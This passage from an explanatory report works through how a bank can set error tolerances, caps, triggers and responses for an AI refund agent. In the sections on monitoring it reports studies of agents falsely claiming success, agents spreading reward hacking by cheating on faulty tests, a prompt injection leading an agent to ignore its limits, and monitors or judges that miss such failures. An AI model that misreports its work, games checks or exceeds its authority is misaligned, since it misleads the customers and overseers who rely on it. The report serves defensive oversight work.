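The remedy is a limit for each group that matters, which the bank might also set at 2%. In a small group, however, the daily error rate can reach that limit by chance. At a true rate of 1%, the bank would expect five errors a day among 500 decisions, but it would see ten or more on about 3% of days, or roughly once a month, with nothing wrong. Over a week the group has 3,500 decisions, and a chance result of 2% becomes very unlikely. The bank can therefore keep the same limit for the group and measure it over a longer period, though it would then detect a real problem later.

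The bank also has to know who belongs to which group. It can tell what language a message is in, but it may hold no record of a customer's disability or ethnicity. The FSB notes that unacceptable bias can be hard to detect, especially when a firm has no access to the data behind a model. It suggests that firms look for bias in the training data, in the design, and in how people use the output. Bias in use can arise even when a model treats two groups equally, for example if staff double-check its refusals for only one of them.

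### Rare, very large losses

The $40 is an average too. Suppose that once in a million decisions the agent misses a decimal point and refunds $500,000 instead of $5,000.00. At 10,000 decisions a day, this happens every 100 days on average, and the overpayments come to about $1.8 million a year. These mistakes raise the error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, but together with the ordinary errors they bring the total to about $3.3 million, which is over the bank's tolerance.

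Testing would probably not have revealed the problem. A pilot of 100,000 decisions has less than a 10% chance of including even one such error, so in most cases the bank would have finished its pilot believing that errors cost $40.

A cap on single losses works better here than any limit on the error rate. If the payment software refuses to pay more than $500 without a person's approval, the bank doesn't need to know how often the agent misplaces a decimal point. The cap has to be in the payment software, outside the agent. An instruction not to exceed $500 is much weaker, because a mistake or a prompt injection can lead the agent to ignore it.

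The bank needs a cap on the daily total as well as on each refund. If a fault made the agent approve every request at the maximum, it could pay out $5 million in a day, more than the whole year's tolerance. If genuine refunds normally come to $350,000 a day, the software could hold all further payments at $500,000 until somebody has looked at them. The worst possible day would then use up a sixth of the year's tolerance.

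### Systems that fail together

Even with good limits for each system, a bank can underestimate the chance of simultaneous breaches if many of its systems run on the same model. Suppose the refund agent and four other systems each have a 2% chance of breaching their limits in any month. If the causes are unrelated, all five will breach in the same month about once every 26 million years. If every breach comes from a fault in the model they share, all five will breach together about once every four years.

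Each system's record looks the same in both cases, with about one breach every 50 months. The bank can tell the two cases apart only by recording which model each system uses and comparing the systems' records.

Shared failures matter partly because banks do not always hold enough in reserve to cover every system failing at once. If the limits of all systems add up to less than the bank's total tolerance, the bank can survive every system reaching its limit at the same time. But a bank may set limits that add up to more than the total, on the assumption that its systems will not all perform badly in the same year. This is reasonable for unrelated systems but much less so for systems built on one model. Staff reserves have the same weakness, since thirty trained people might be a credible fallback for any one of the five systems but far too few for all of them.

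One remedy is for the bank to set a joint limit on the total daily cost of errors from all the systems that use a given model, and to assign an owner to that total. The bank could also treat simultaneous warnings as more serious than separate ones, for instance by requiring an investigation of the model itself when three of the five systems pass their warning levels in the same week. It could also refuse to put a new system on a model if the fallback staff could not cope with losing all the systems that depend on that model.

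### Limits on what an agent may do

The caps on refunds are limits on authority, which restrict what an agent can do however well or badly it reasons. They suit agents because a bank can set them before it has any record of the agent's errors. The FSB's June consultation suggests several, including:

- prohibiting some actions and requiring a person's approval for others;
- requiring approval, or the approval of two people, for transactions above a set value;
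- keeping agents away from payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment;
- restricting an agent's access to data, software and other agents until the firm is confident that it can use them safely.

Setting the payment value above which a person must approve involves a trade-off, and the bank can estimate both sides. Suppose 3% of refund requests exceed $500. That gives staff 300 approvals a day, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each, which about four people could do. If the bank lowered the threshold to $50 and sent 30% of requests to staff, it would need about forty people and would have rebuilt much of the team that the agent replaced. The lower threshold might not even be safer, because people who approve hundreds of nearly identical requests tend to stop reading them. The FSB suggests investigating cases where staff consistently approve what an agent recommends.

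A bank may require approval for an action because of its size or because it is hard to undo. If the agent credits the wrong customer's account at the same bank, staff can usually reverse the entry. It is much harder to reverse a payment to an account abroad, recover a deleted file or recall an email sent to the wrong person. A bank might therefore let the agent credit $400 to a customer's own account without approval, but require approval to send $50 anywhere else.

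A list of permitted tools should also account for combinations of tools. An agent that can both pay refunds and update customers' bank details can send a customer's refund to a fraudster's account, though each step looks routine on its own. The bank could give the two tasks to separate agents, as it has long given them to separate employees.

People disagree about how far this comparison with employees should go. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, argued in November 2026 that banks and wealth managers must set strict limits on agents that handle clients' money. He pointed out that a family office does not approve every trade its outside manager makes, and asked why an agent should get "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). On this view, the mandate a bank would give a person is a good model for an agent's limits.

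The FSB's June draft suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped this idea from the final version, according to a short Chinese news report, 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026). The FSB now warns that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways, and asks firms to define when an agent must seek a person's approval.

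Menon's argument works well as an upper bound on an agent's authority, which should not exceed that of a trusted person in the same job. But a mandate written for a person omits limits that an agent needs. A portfolio manager makes perhaps a few dozen trades a day, so nobody writes down a maximum of 5,000. Most managers would also understand that splitting a large trade into small ones to avoid a cap breaks the rule, and would fear losing their jobs if they did it. An agent's mandate has to state how often the agent may act and the total it may reach, as well as the maximum size of each action.

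Banks will also deal with agents authorised by someone else, such as a customer's own assistant. Singapore is developing a common protocol to help banks check what such an agent may do and how much it can access, as CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what else firms need for agents, which may lead to more guidance, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

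### Using risk tiers to save work

A large bank may have hundreds of AI systems and cannot fully derive limits for each one. Risk tiers let it concentrate on the systems that could do the most harm. A tool that helps staff draft internal notes might go in the lowest tier, with a standard set of permitted uses and an occasional check. The refund agent might go in the middle tier, with the rates and caps described above. An agent that can move customers' savings might go in the top tier and need a person's approval for every transfer until it has a long record.

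The FSB says that systems that matter more to the firm or carry more risk may justify higher performance requirements and a lower tolerance for errors. It also wants firms to reassess systems periodically and at milestones, because firms often try AI in minor operations before extending it to critical ones. A refund agent that starts with $5 card fees and later handles disputed mortgage payments has changed tier, even if its software is the same.

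Assigning tiers by the risk that remains after controls can lead a bank to remove the controls that made the risk low. The FSB calls this *residual risk* and distinguishes it from *inherent risk*, the risk before any controls. Suppose the bank puts the refund agent in a low tier because its payment cap leaves little residual risk. A year later, a reviewer sees that low-tier systems do not need payment caps and removes the agent's cap. If the bank assigns tiers by inherent risk instead, the agent stays in the tier that requires the cap.

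### What can "zero appetite" mean?

Boards often declare zero appetite for certain harms, such as privacy breaches. Taken literally, this means the harm must never happen, which no probabilistic system can guarantee. Suppose the refund agent shows one customer's details to another only once in a million decisions, an excellent record. At 3.65 million decisions a year, the bank should still expect three or four leaks annually and has less than a 3% chance of a year without any.

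To have a 95% chance of a year without a leak, the agent would need a leak rate of at most one in about 71 million decisions. The bank could not verify that rate in advance, because 95% confidence would require testing about 213 million cases without a leak, which is 58 years of the agent's normal work.

The phrase becomes workable if it means that every occurrence requires action, in which case the board has in effect set a trigger at one. After any leak, the privacy officer might have to investigate the same day, and the agent might lose access to the data involved until someone finds the cause. The bank could do this properly three or four times a year.

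A board can test its wording by asking how often it would require action. "Zero appetite for incorrect refunds" would require action about 100 times a day at the agent's normal rate. Staff would soon treat the response as a formality, or classify errors as something else. The board should instead state a number for the incorrect refunds it can accept. If it cannot accept any, it should not use the agent, and it could not use people either, because they also make errors.

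A bank can make some harms much rarer by removing the means to cause them. The refund agent needs to see a transaction but probably not the customer's home address, and it can't reveal the address if it has no access to it. This is usually the best way to act on a zero appetite, but access controls sometimes fail, so the bank still needs its rule for what happens after a leak.

### Perfection, or the people the system replaces?

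A limit of 2% allows up to 200 errors a day. The staff who used to decide refunds also made mistakes. If they got 3% of refunds wrong, rejecting the agent for its 1% error rate would leave customers with three times as many errors. Critics of an AI system often overlook this because they compare it with a process that makes no mistakes.

A comparison with the existing process can also count against AI. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank built a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the older, non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently perform better, including on stability, and its training data did not represent the conditions it would face in use. It was also harder to assess, and the bank postponed it and kept the old model. If the bank had instead set a target of, say, 95% accuracy and both models had met it, the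 bank might have approved the new one.

But beating the staff's average is too weak a standard on its own. Thirty people make different mistakes, so a customer who asks again may reach someone who gets it right. The agent is likely to give the same wrong answer every time to everyone in the same position. It can also make more errors in total, because more people ask for refunds when asking is easy. If the old team handled 2,000 requests a day with a 3% error rate, it made 60 errors. The agent handles 10,000 with a 1% error rate and makes 100. Most of those customers are better off, but the bank has more mistakes to find and correct.

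The staff's record does not change the bank's tolerance either. At 10,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 3% would cost $4.38 million a year, well over the $3 million that the bank has decided to accept. The limit applies to the refund process, whoever carries it out. Comparing the agent with the staff helps the bank judge whether switching the agent off would help. If the agent's error rate reaches 2.2%, the bank has to act, but handing every request to a team that gets 3% wrong would raise the error rate.

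A fair test therefore compares the agent with whatever the bank would otherwise use, on the same requests and by the same measures, including error rates for small groups and the largest single losses. This requires the team's error rate, which many firms have never measured. The bank can measure it by having the team and the agent independently decide the same few thousand requests, then asking a third person to review every disagreement and a sample of the agreements. It has to do this before the agent replaces the team.

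## Which signals should set off a trigger, and at what level?

The refund agent has a limit of 2% on its error rate, but the bank never sees that rate directly. It sees the number of requests and refunds, the results of the few hundred decisions staff have time to check each day, and complaints from some unhappy customers. The bank has to decide which of these signals should set off the trigger, and at what level. Early signals are mostly weak evidence of harm, and the best evidence can take a year to arrive.

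### What each signal catches

| Signal | What it catches | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | New kinds of request, broken data feeds | Hours to days | Changes in the right answer when requests look the same |
| Output changes, such as the share of refunds approved | Sudden faults, a supplier's update | Minutes to days | Wrong payments and wrong refusals that cancel out |
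| Audited errors | Common mistakes of any kind | Days | Rare mistakes outside the sample |
| Complaints | Harm that customers notice | Days to months | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
| Staff overrides | Recommendations that staff reject | Hours to days | Anything staff approve without reading |
| Actions outside permitted bounds | An agent exceeding its authority | Seconds | Harmful actions that nobody thought to prohibit |

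A customer may complain about a wrongly refused refund, but hardly anyone complains about getting money they weren't owed, so complaints will fall if the agent starts paying everybody. A drop in overrides is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped paying attention.

For agents, the most useful signal is an attempt to go outside permitted bounds, because the payment software can record it immediately and with certainty. A single attempt can be enough to set off the trigger. In one of the FSB's examples of performance testing, staff try to push an agent into forbidden actions, such as accessing financial accounts. The firm can also give the agent a checklist and investigate whenever it skips a step. The FSB suggests watching for agents that read more customer records than their task needs, which can be an early sign of trouble even when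 the agent has permission to read them.

For text with no single correct answer, the FSB gives the example of a firm that uses a language model to summarise prospectuses. Staff run the same query several times, hours or days apart, to see whether the answers stay similar. This is a simple way to notice that a supplier has changed the model. The check measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

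### Measuring a shift in the inputs

Lenders commonly measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share of cases today with its share when the bank built the model:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose 80% of refund requests used to concern fees and 20% concerned disputed purchases, and the split is now 60/40. Fees contribute (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80), or 0.058. Disputes contribute (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20), or 0.139. The PSI is their sum, about 0.20.

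By custom, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so 0.20 calls for a closer look. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues trace these thresholds to Lewis, who wrote an early textbook on credit scoring, and point out that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. Practice also varies. Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold in financial services. Significance tests don't solve the problem, because with a very large sample even a trivial change is statistically significant.

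A high PSI does not prove harm, wherever the threshold is set. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of fee requests and 3% of disputes wrong. The shift to 60/40, which has a PSI of 0.20, raises its overall error rate from 1% to 1.5%, the bank's warning level. If the agent instead gets 1.2% of fee requests and 0.2% of disputes wrong, the same shift, with the same PSI, lowers the rate from 1% to 0.8%.

The inputs can also shift when customers haven't changed. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing, the whole population looks riskier. A high PSI is therefore a good reason to audit more decisions for a while, but not to switch a system off.

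### When the truth arrives late

A lender that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out whether its predictions were right. If it makes 400 decisions each working day, it will have made about 100,000 before it can fully check the first day's predictions. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its loss figures don't include wrong refusals.

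Solozobov tested how much early signals can help during the wait, using 590,540 online transactions over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data, then altered the later data in known ways. When noise was added to three of the inputs, the monitors detected it in every period. In another run, the inputs stayed the same but a growing share of the fraudulent transactions were relabeled "legitimate", which changed the relation between inputs and fraud. The recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, but the monitors' readings were exactly the same as when nothing had changed.

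The second result was certain in advance, since a monitor that doesn't use outcome data cannot detect changes in outcomes. The experiment usefully demonstrates a limit that a better drift monitor will not remove. If fraudsters learn to make their purchases look like everyone else's, the bank will find out only by checking which purchases were fraudulent. The FSB's fraud-model example accordingly includes collecting realised outcomes and checking whether fraudsters have changed their behaviour.

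When outcomes are slow or scarce, the FSB suggests comparing the system's output with that of another model, preferably one that uses different data or methods. The bank has a quicker option for refunds, because a trained person can usually work out the right answer from the file the same day.

### How many errors should set off the trigger?

Suppose staff audit a random sample of 400 of the agent's 10,000 decisions each day. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours. They will find four errors on an average day at the normal error rate of 1%, and eight at the 2% limit. The bank sets the trigger at nine, the first count above the limit.

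The number of errors found varies by chance, and the Poisson distribution approximates how much. When the average is four, the chance of finding nine or more is:

P(9 or more) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!, summed over k from 0 to 8

At the normal error rate, the chance of finding nine or more errors in a day is 2.1%, so the trigger fires falsely about once every 47 days. If the error rate rises to 2%, the average number found each day becomes eight, and the chance of finding nine or more rises to 41%. The bank then catches the rise after about two and a half days on average. By then the agent has made roughly 250 more errors than normal, at a cost of about $10,000.

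The bank can change either figure by moving the trigger or by auditing more:

| Design | Average days between false alarms | Average days to catch a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 audits, trigger at 8 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 400 audits, trigger at 9 | 47 | 2.5 |
| 400 audits, trigger at 10 | 123 | 3.5 |
| 800 audits, trigger at 16 | 122 | 1.9 |

With 400 audits, the bank can reduce false alarms only by accepting slower detection. Doubling the audits to 800 and raising the trigger from ten to 16 would catch the rise in about half the time, with almost the same number of false alarms, but would require five or six more people.

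Whether nine or ten is better depends on what a false alarm costs. A trigger at nine produces about five more false alarms a year than one at ten, but it catches each real rise about a day earlier, which saves $4,300. If the bank expects two real rises a year, nine is cheaper if a false alarm costs less than about $1,800. A few hours of investigation would probably cost less than that, but stopping the agent for a day would cost far more. The bank should therefore choose the trigger's level and the action it sets off together.

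False alarms also add up across systems. A bank with 100 systems, each with a trigger like this one, would get about two false alarms a day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. To prevent this, the bank would need higher trigger levels, more auditing or triggers on fewer systems.

A daily count is too slow to catch a sudden fault. If half of the agent's decisions become wrong at ten in the morning, auditors checking 50 cases an hour will find nine errors in a little over 20 minutes. The trigger should therefore fire at the ninth error rather than at the end of the day.

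### Control charts and cumulative sums

The trigger at nine is a simple *control chart*, a tool factories have used since the 1920s. It plots an indicator over time, with lines marking its normal range. By convention, the lines are three standard deviations from the average. For a Poisson count with an average of four, the standard deviation is two, so the upper line is at ten.

The lower line would be at minus two, and a count can't be negative, so a chart of daily errors can never show that there are suspiciously few. For the share of refunds approved, both the upper and lower lines matter, and the bank should set them from its own history. If 70% of 10,000 requests are normally approved, the textbook formula allows a range of only about 68.6% to 71.4%, and ordinary differences between Mondays and Saturdays could push the share outside that range every week.

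A control chart considers each day separately, so it can miss a modest rise that lasts. The *cumulative sum* test, which Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward. Each day the bank takes the previous total, adds the number of errors found and subtracts an allowance, here six, which is halfway between the four expected at the normal rate and the eight expected at the limit. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

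new total = max(0, old total + errors found − 6)

Suppose the trigger fires when the total reaches four, and auditors find seven, eight, five and eight errors on successive days. The total goes to 1, 3, 2 and then 4, so the trigger fires on the fourth day, although no day reached nine errors. With 400 audits a day, this test gives a false alarm about every 80 days and catches a rise to 2% in 2.6 days. It is nearly as fast as a trigger set at nine errors in a day, with about 40% fewer false alarms and no extra auditing, but it is harder to explain to a duty manager.

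The general version adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is under the faulty state than under the normal one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it within a single text to find where a language model starts making things up. In theory, no other rule detects a change faster for the same rate of false alarms, provided the firm knows how the indicator behaves in both states. If its assumptions are wrong, the sum accumulates noise. A bank knows a good deal about normal error counts but much less about what a new kind of failure will look like.

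### Can one language model grade another?

Auditing 400 decisions a day is expensive, so many firms have a second language model grade the work of the first. ECB Banking Supervision, the part of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, reported in November 2025 that banks using AI against fraud combined regular monitoring with expert reviews, and that few had automated validation tools. Automated grading would let them check every decision, but it is only useful if the grader detects the errors.

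Even a fairly good grader blurs the signal. Suppose it catches 60% of the refund agent's errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. At an error rate of 1%, it flags about 1.6% of decisions, and at 2% it flags about 2.2%. The errors have doubled and the indicator has risen by little more than a third. The bank can correct for this if it has measured the grader against human audits:

estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

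The correction fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and is graded by a built-in language model. In one batch of test conversations, the grader caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

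This was mostly a setup fault. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its quality scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a fixed rule. The scoring form also had no category for mistakes in a customer's basket or order confirmation, so 113 of 114 notes about such mistakes ended up under "brand voice". Buying a better judge without fixing the setup could therefore produce the same zero. The test conversations included many difficult orders, so the gate might do better on ordinary traffic.

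Other failures come from the judge itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families, with a database recording what each agent had done. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in almost half of the failed runs. For example, it might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when it hadn't.

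Language models were poor at noticing these false claims, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, the best language model found 13% of the false claims. A much simpler program that counts words, trained on labelled examples, found 72%, though half of its flags were false alarms. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The bank can check the refund agent's claims itself by comparing each message that promises a refund with the payment ledger.

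*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also supports checking the result directly. It covers 2,823 agent runs and compares 11 monitors, each held to the same limit on false alarms. The monitors missed agents that silently gave up partway, but a basic check of whether the task was complete caught all seven such cases. Normal behaviour also depended heavily on how a firm had set up its agent, so a trigger level that works in one deployment may be useless in another.

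Judges do better on some tasks. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests detection of agents that break their instructions, a language model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. That share falls when rogue runs are rarer. If one run in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct, so staff would investigate about 60 runs for each real case.

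At the largest scale so far, OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, according to IT Brief UK, a trade publication. About 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't reveal problems that both they and the monitor missed.

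A monitor that raises no alerts is hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a live agent system that ran for 26 days without the power to act and then for 12 days with it. It raised no alerts in those 12 days. Under rules fixed beforehand, the paper reports the monitor's precision (the share of alerts that are correct) as undefined and does not count the lack of alerts as success.

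### What if the system is confidently wrong?

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output, and a firm might have people step in when the score is low. The FSB's June consultation gives this as an example of human oversight. Shankar Siva objected in *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026, that a confidence score is the system's "testimony about itself". If the refund agent accepts a forged receipt and reports 98% confidence, no one reviews the case, because the trigger catches only mistakes with low scores.

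Siva, a governance and risk adviser, proposes testing whether the trigger, the information the overseer sees, and the means of stopping the system are each independent of the system. For the refund agent, independence might mean a trigger based on audits, auditors who read the customer's messages instead of the agent's summary, and a switch in the payment software. If any part depends on the agent, Siva would treat the arrangement as part of the system and add other safeguards. He also warns that if many firms rely on the confidence scores of one popular model, a fault in those scores will weaken all their controls at once.

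An independent check doesn't have to be done by a person. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an industry body, asked the FSB not to label the practice "human oversight", because firms might then assign people to checks that add little. An automatic comparison with the payment ledger would pass Siva's test, but a manager's review would not if the manager read only the agent's own reports.

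The evidence on confidence scores mostly supports Siva. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and compared their answers with recorded human decisions. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and 27 too high on some comments.

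Discussion among agents may make their confidence a less reliable signal. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose by about 10 points, to nearly 90%, during discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and by about 6 points during those that ended in a right one.

#### Better calibration

One reply is to fix the confidence scores. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training can take a model "from being confidently wrong to being uncertain when wrong".

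With calibrated scores, the bank can calculate when the agent should hand a case to a person:

hand over if confidence is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $40, the agent should hand over for review any case in which its confidence is below 87.5%. If its confidence scores are 10 percentage points too high, it will keep cases in which it really has a 78% chance of being right. Each of those cases costs the bank almost $9 in expected errors, while a review would cost $5.

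DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to apply this rule. When told how accurate its prediction was likely to be, the model applied the rule almost perfectly, even on a type of task it had not seen. Without that figure, it made the right choice about 84% of the time. The training had taught it to do the calculation, but a bank usually won't have the accuracy figure that the calculation requires.

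Calibration also has a limit that training can't remove. If the agent is perfectly calibrated and has 99% confidence in each of 9,000 daily decisions, it will get about 90 of them wrong, and a low-confidence trigger will catch none of those errors. Drift makes this worse, because a model calibrated on last year's requests can stay just as confident on this year's while getting more of them wrong. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a cumulative sum test to detect when a model's probabilities stop matching the results. That test would meet Siva's criterion, but it needs the true outcomes, which brings back the delay.

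The bank could still use confidence scores to pick extra cases for review, as long as its trigger doesn't depend on them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' scores are too high to read as probabilities but help to rank cases.

#### A separate monitor

A second reply is to have a different model do the checking. This works to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how often two models will both accept the same false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

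shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims will be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%.

The study tested 15 openly available models on five sets of claims. Under one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a bank gains little by choosing a checker from another supplier if that checker is worse at the task.

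Adding more checkers has limited benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine language models judging together provide about as much information as two independent judges, and that no number of current models would provide more than the equivalent of about 2.6. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

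Checks of a different kind work better, but only if the other judges can't outvote them. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a result from a separate verification procedure replaced one vote on a panel of seven. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the panel split four to three, but changed nothing when at least five judges agreed. If the ledger shows that a customer has already received a refund, that record alone should set off the trigger, even if all the models approve the refund.

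#### Random audits

Random audits address Siva's objection most directly, because the agent's confidence has no effect on which cases people check. The calculation with nine errors depends on this random selection. If the bank audited only low-confidence cases, it would learn nothing about the other decisions, and its error count would change whenever the confidence scores did.

Audits are poor at catching rare harms. The bank checks 4% of decisions, so it would catch about 4% of privacy leaks. With three or four leaks a year, it would find one about every seven years. Rare and serious harms need automatic checks on every case, such as software that compares the account number in each reply with the customer's own.

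Auditors also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight. If the bank's auditors miss a third of the agent's errors, they will find about five a day instead of eight when the true rate doubles to 2%. The trigger at nine will then take 11 days to fire instead of two and a half. The bank can estimate the share that auditors miss by having two people check some of the same cases, and then lower the trigger to match.

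### Failures that spread between agents

The false-alarm calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

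When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A blocked attempt is therefore a warning sign, and a bank that counts only successful violations will notice the problem late. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

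The results may not apply directly to banking. All the tasks were in programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But cheating could spread in any firm whose agents share a case history. If one copy of the refund agent finds that marking customers as "verified" gets refunds past an automatic check, the other copies can read about it in the file.

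Errors that come in groups also make false alarms more frequent. Suppose auditors still find four errors on an average day at the normal rate, but the errors always come in pairs with a common cause. The chance of finding nine or more in a day rises from 2.1% to 5.3%, and false alarms come every 19 days instead of every 47. The bank can check for grouping by comparing the variance of its daily error counts with their average, since the two are equal under the Poisson distribution. If the variance is much larger, the bank should set the trigger level from its own records instead of the Poisson formula, and auditors should note which errors share a cause.

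## What should happen when a trigger fires, and who decides?

When auditors find a ninth error in a day, the refund agent may be failing, or the sample may be unlucky, which happens about once every 47 days. Stopping the agent every time would often leave thousands of customers waiting for no reason. If the bank waited for certainty, a real fault could cost more than it is willing to lose. The bank therefore needs responses of different strengths. It has to decide beforehand which response each trigger sets off, who can order it, and what would justify returning to normal.

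### From a closer look to a full stop

The FSB suggested in its June consultation that firms match their response to what they find. Mild concern might call for more testing and closer monitoring, while poor results can mean that a system needs updating, redeveloping or retiring. In between, a firm can adjust the system's outputs, add human oversight, or limit the system to lower-risk work until the concern passes. For the refund agent, the bank might set out its responses like this:

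| Response | When it fits | Who may order it | Automatic? | What permits a return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Nine audited errors in a day, or a large shift in inputs | Duty manager | Only the alert | An explanation, or a week of normal audits |
| Restrict volume or authority | Error rate above the 1.5% warning level | Duty manager | Yes, for payment caps | Two weeks below 1.5% |
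| Send cases to people | Errors concentrated in one kind of request | Duty manager | Yes, if software can identify the cases | A passed test on that kind of request |
| Switch to a fallback | Agent clearly worse than the fallback | Head of refunds | Yes, if the agent stops responding | Known cause and a passed test on all kinds of request |
| Roll back | Trouble that began with an update | Head of refunds, with the technology team | Rarely | New version passes the tests it failed |
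| Stop | Fast losses, or actions outside the agent's authority | Anyone on duty | Yes, above fixed caps | Known cause, tested fix and the risk function's agreement |

The middle rows are often the most useful. Suppose auditors trace the extra errors to disputed purchases, which make up 2,000 of the day's requests. The bank can send all the disputes to its refund staff and let the agent continue with the other 8,000 requests. If the staff can handle 1,500 disputes a day, the backlog grows by 500 a day, which the bank could tolerate for a week while it looks for the cause.

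A rollback restores the old version of the agent but does not correct the decisions the new version made. The bank should test the old version on current requests before relying on it.

Like the payment caps, the kill switch should be in the payment software, outside the agent. The FSB suggests giving each agent its own identifier, which would let the bank cut off one agent without stopping the others. The bank also needs a record of unfinished work. If the agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, it could pay the customer again after the restart.

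NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook for its AI framework, describes when a firm may need to bypass or deactivate a system, such as when risks exceed the firm's tolerance, when the firm lacks the capacity to fix a problem, or when it cannot reduce an approaching danger in time. NIST also notes that performance outside the intended use does not always increase risk. If the agent suddenly makes half as many errors as usual, the bank should find out why, but it has no reason to switch the agent off.

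### How long does the bank have?

The time available depends on how fast a fault causes losses:

time available = loss accepted from one incident ÷ loss per hour

Suppose the bank accepts a loss of up to $50,000 from any one incident, and a fault gives the agent a 30% error rate. At 10,000 decisions a day, the agent makes 125 errors an hour, which cost $5,000. The bank then has ten hours to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent.

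Other faults allow much more time or much less:

| Fault | Extra loss | Time until the loss reaches $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate rises from 1% to 2% | $4,000 a day | 12.5 days |
| Error rate rises to 30% | About $5,000 an hour | 10 hours |
| Agent pays $500 on every request | About $194,000 an hour | 15 minutes |

A daily audit is fast enough for the slow rise but may be too late for the 30% fault. A fault that begins just after a review can run for 24 hours and cost $120,000. A trigger that fires at the ninth error would catch this fault in about 36 minutes, but only while the auditors are working. If the fault starts at 6 p.m. and the auditors return at 9 a.m. the next day, the agent will have lost $75,000 by then.

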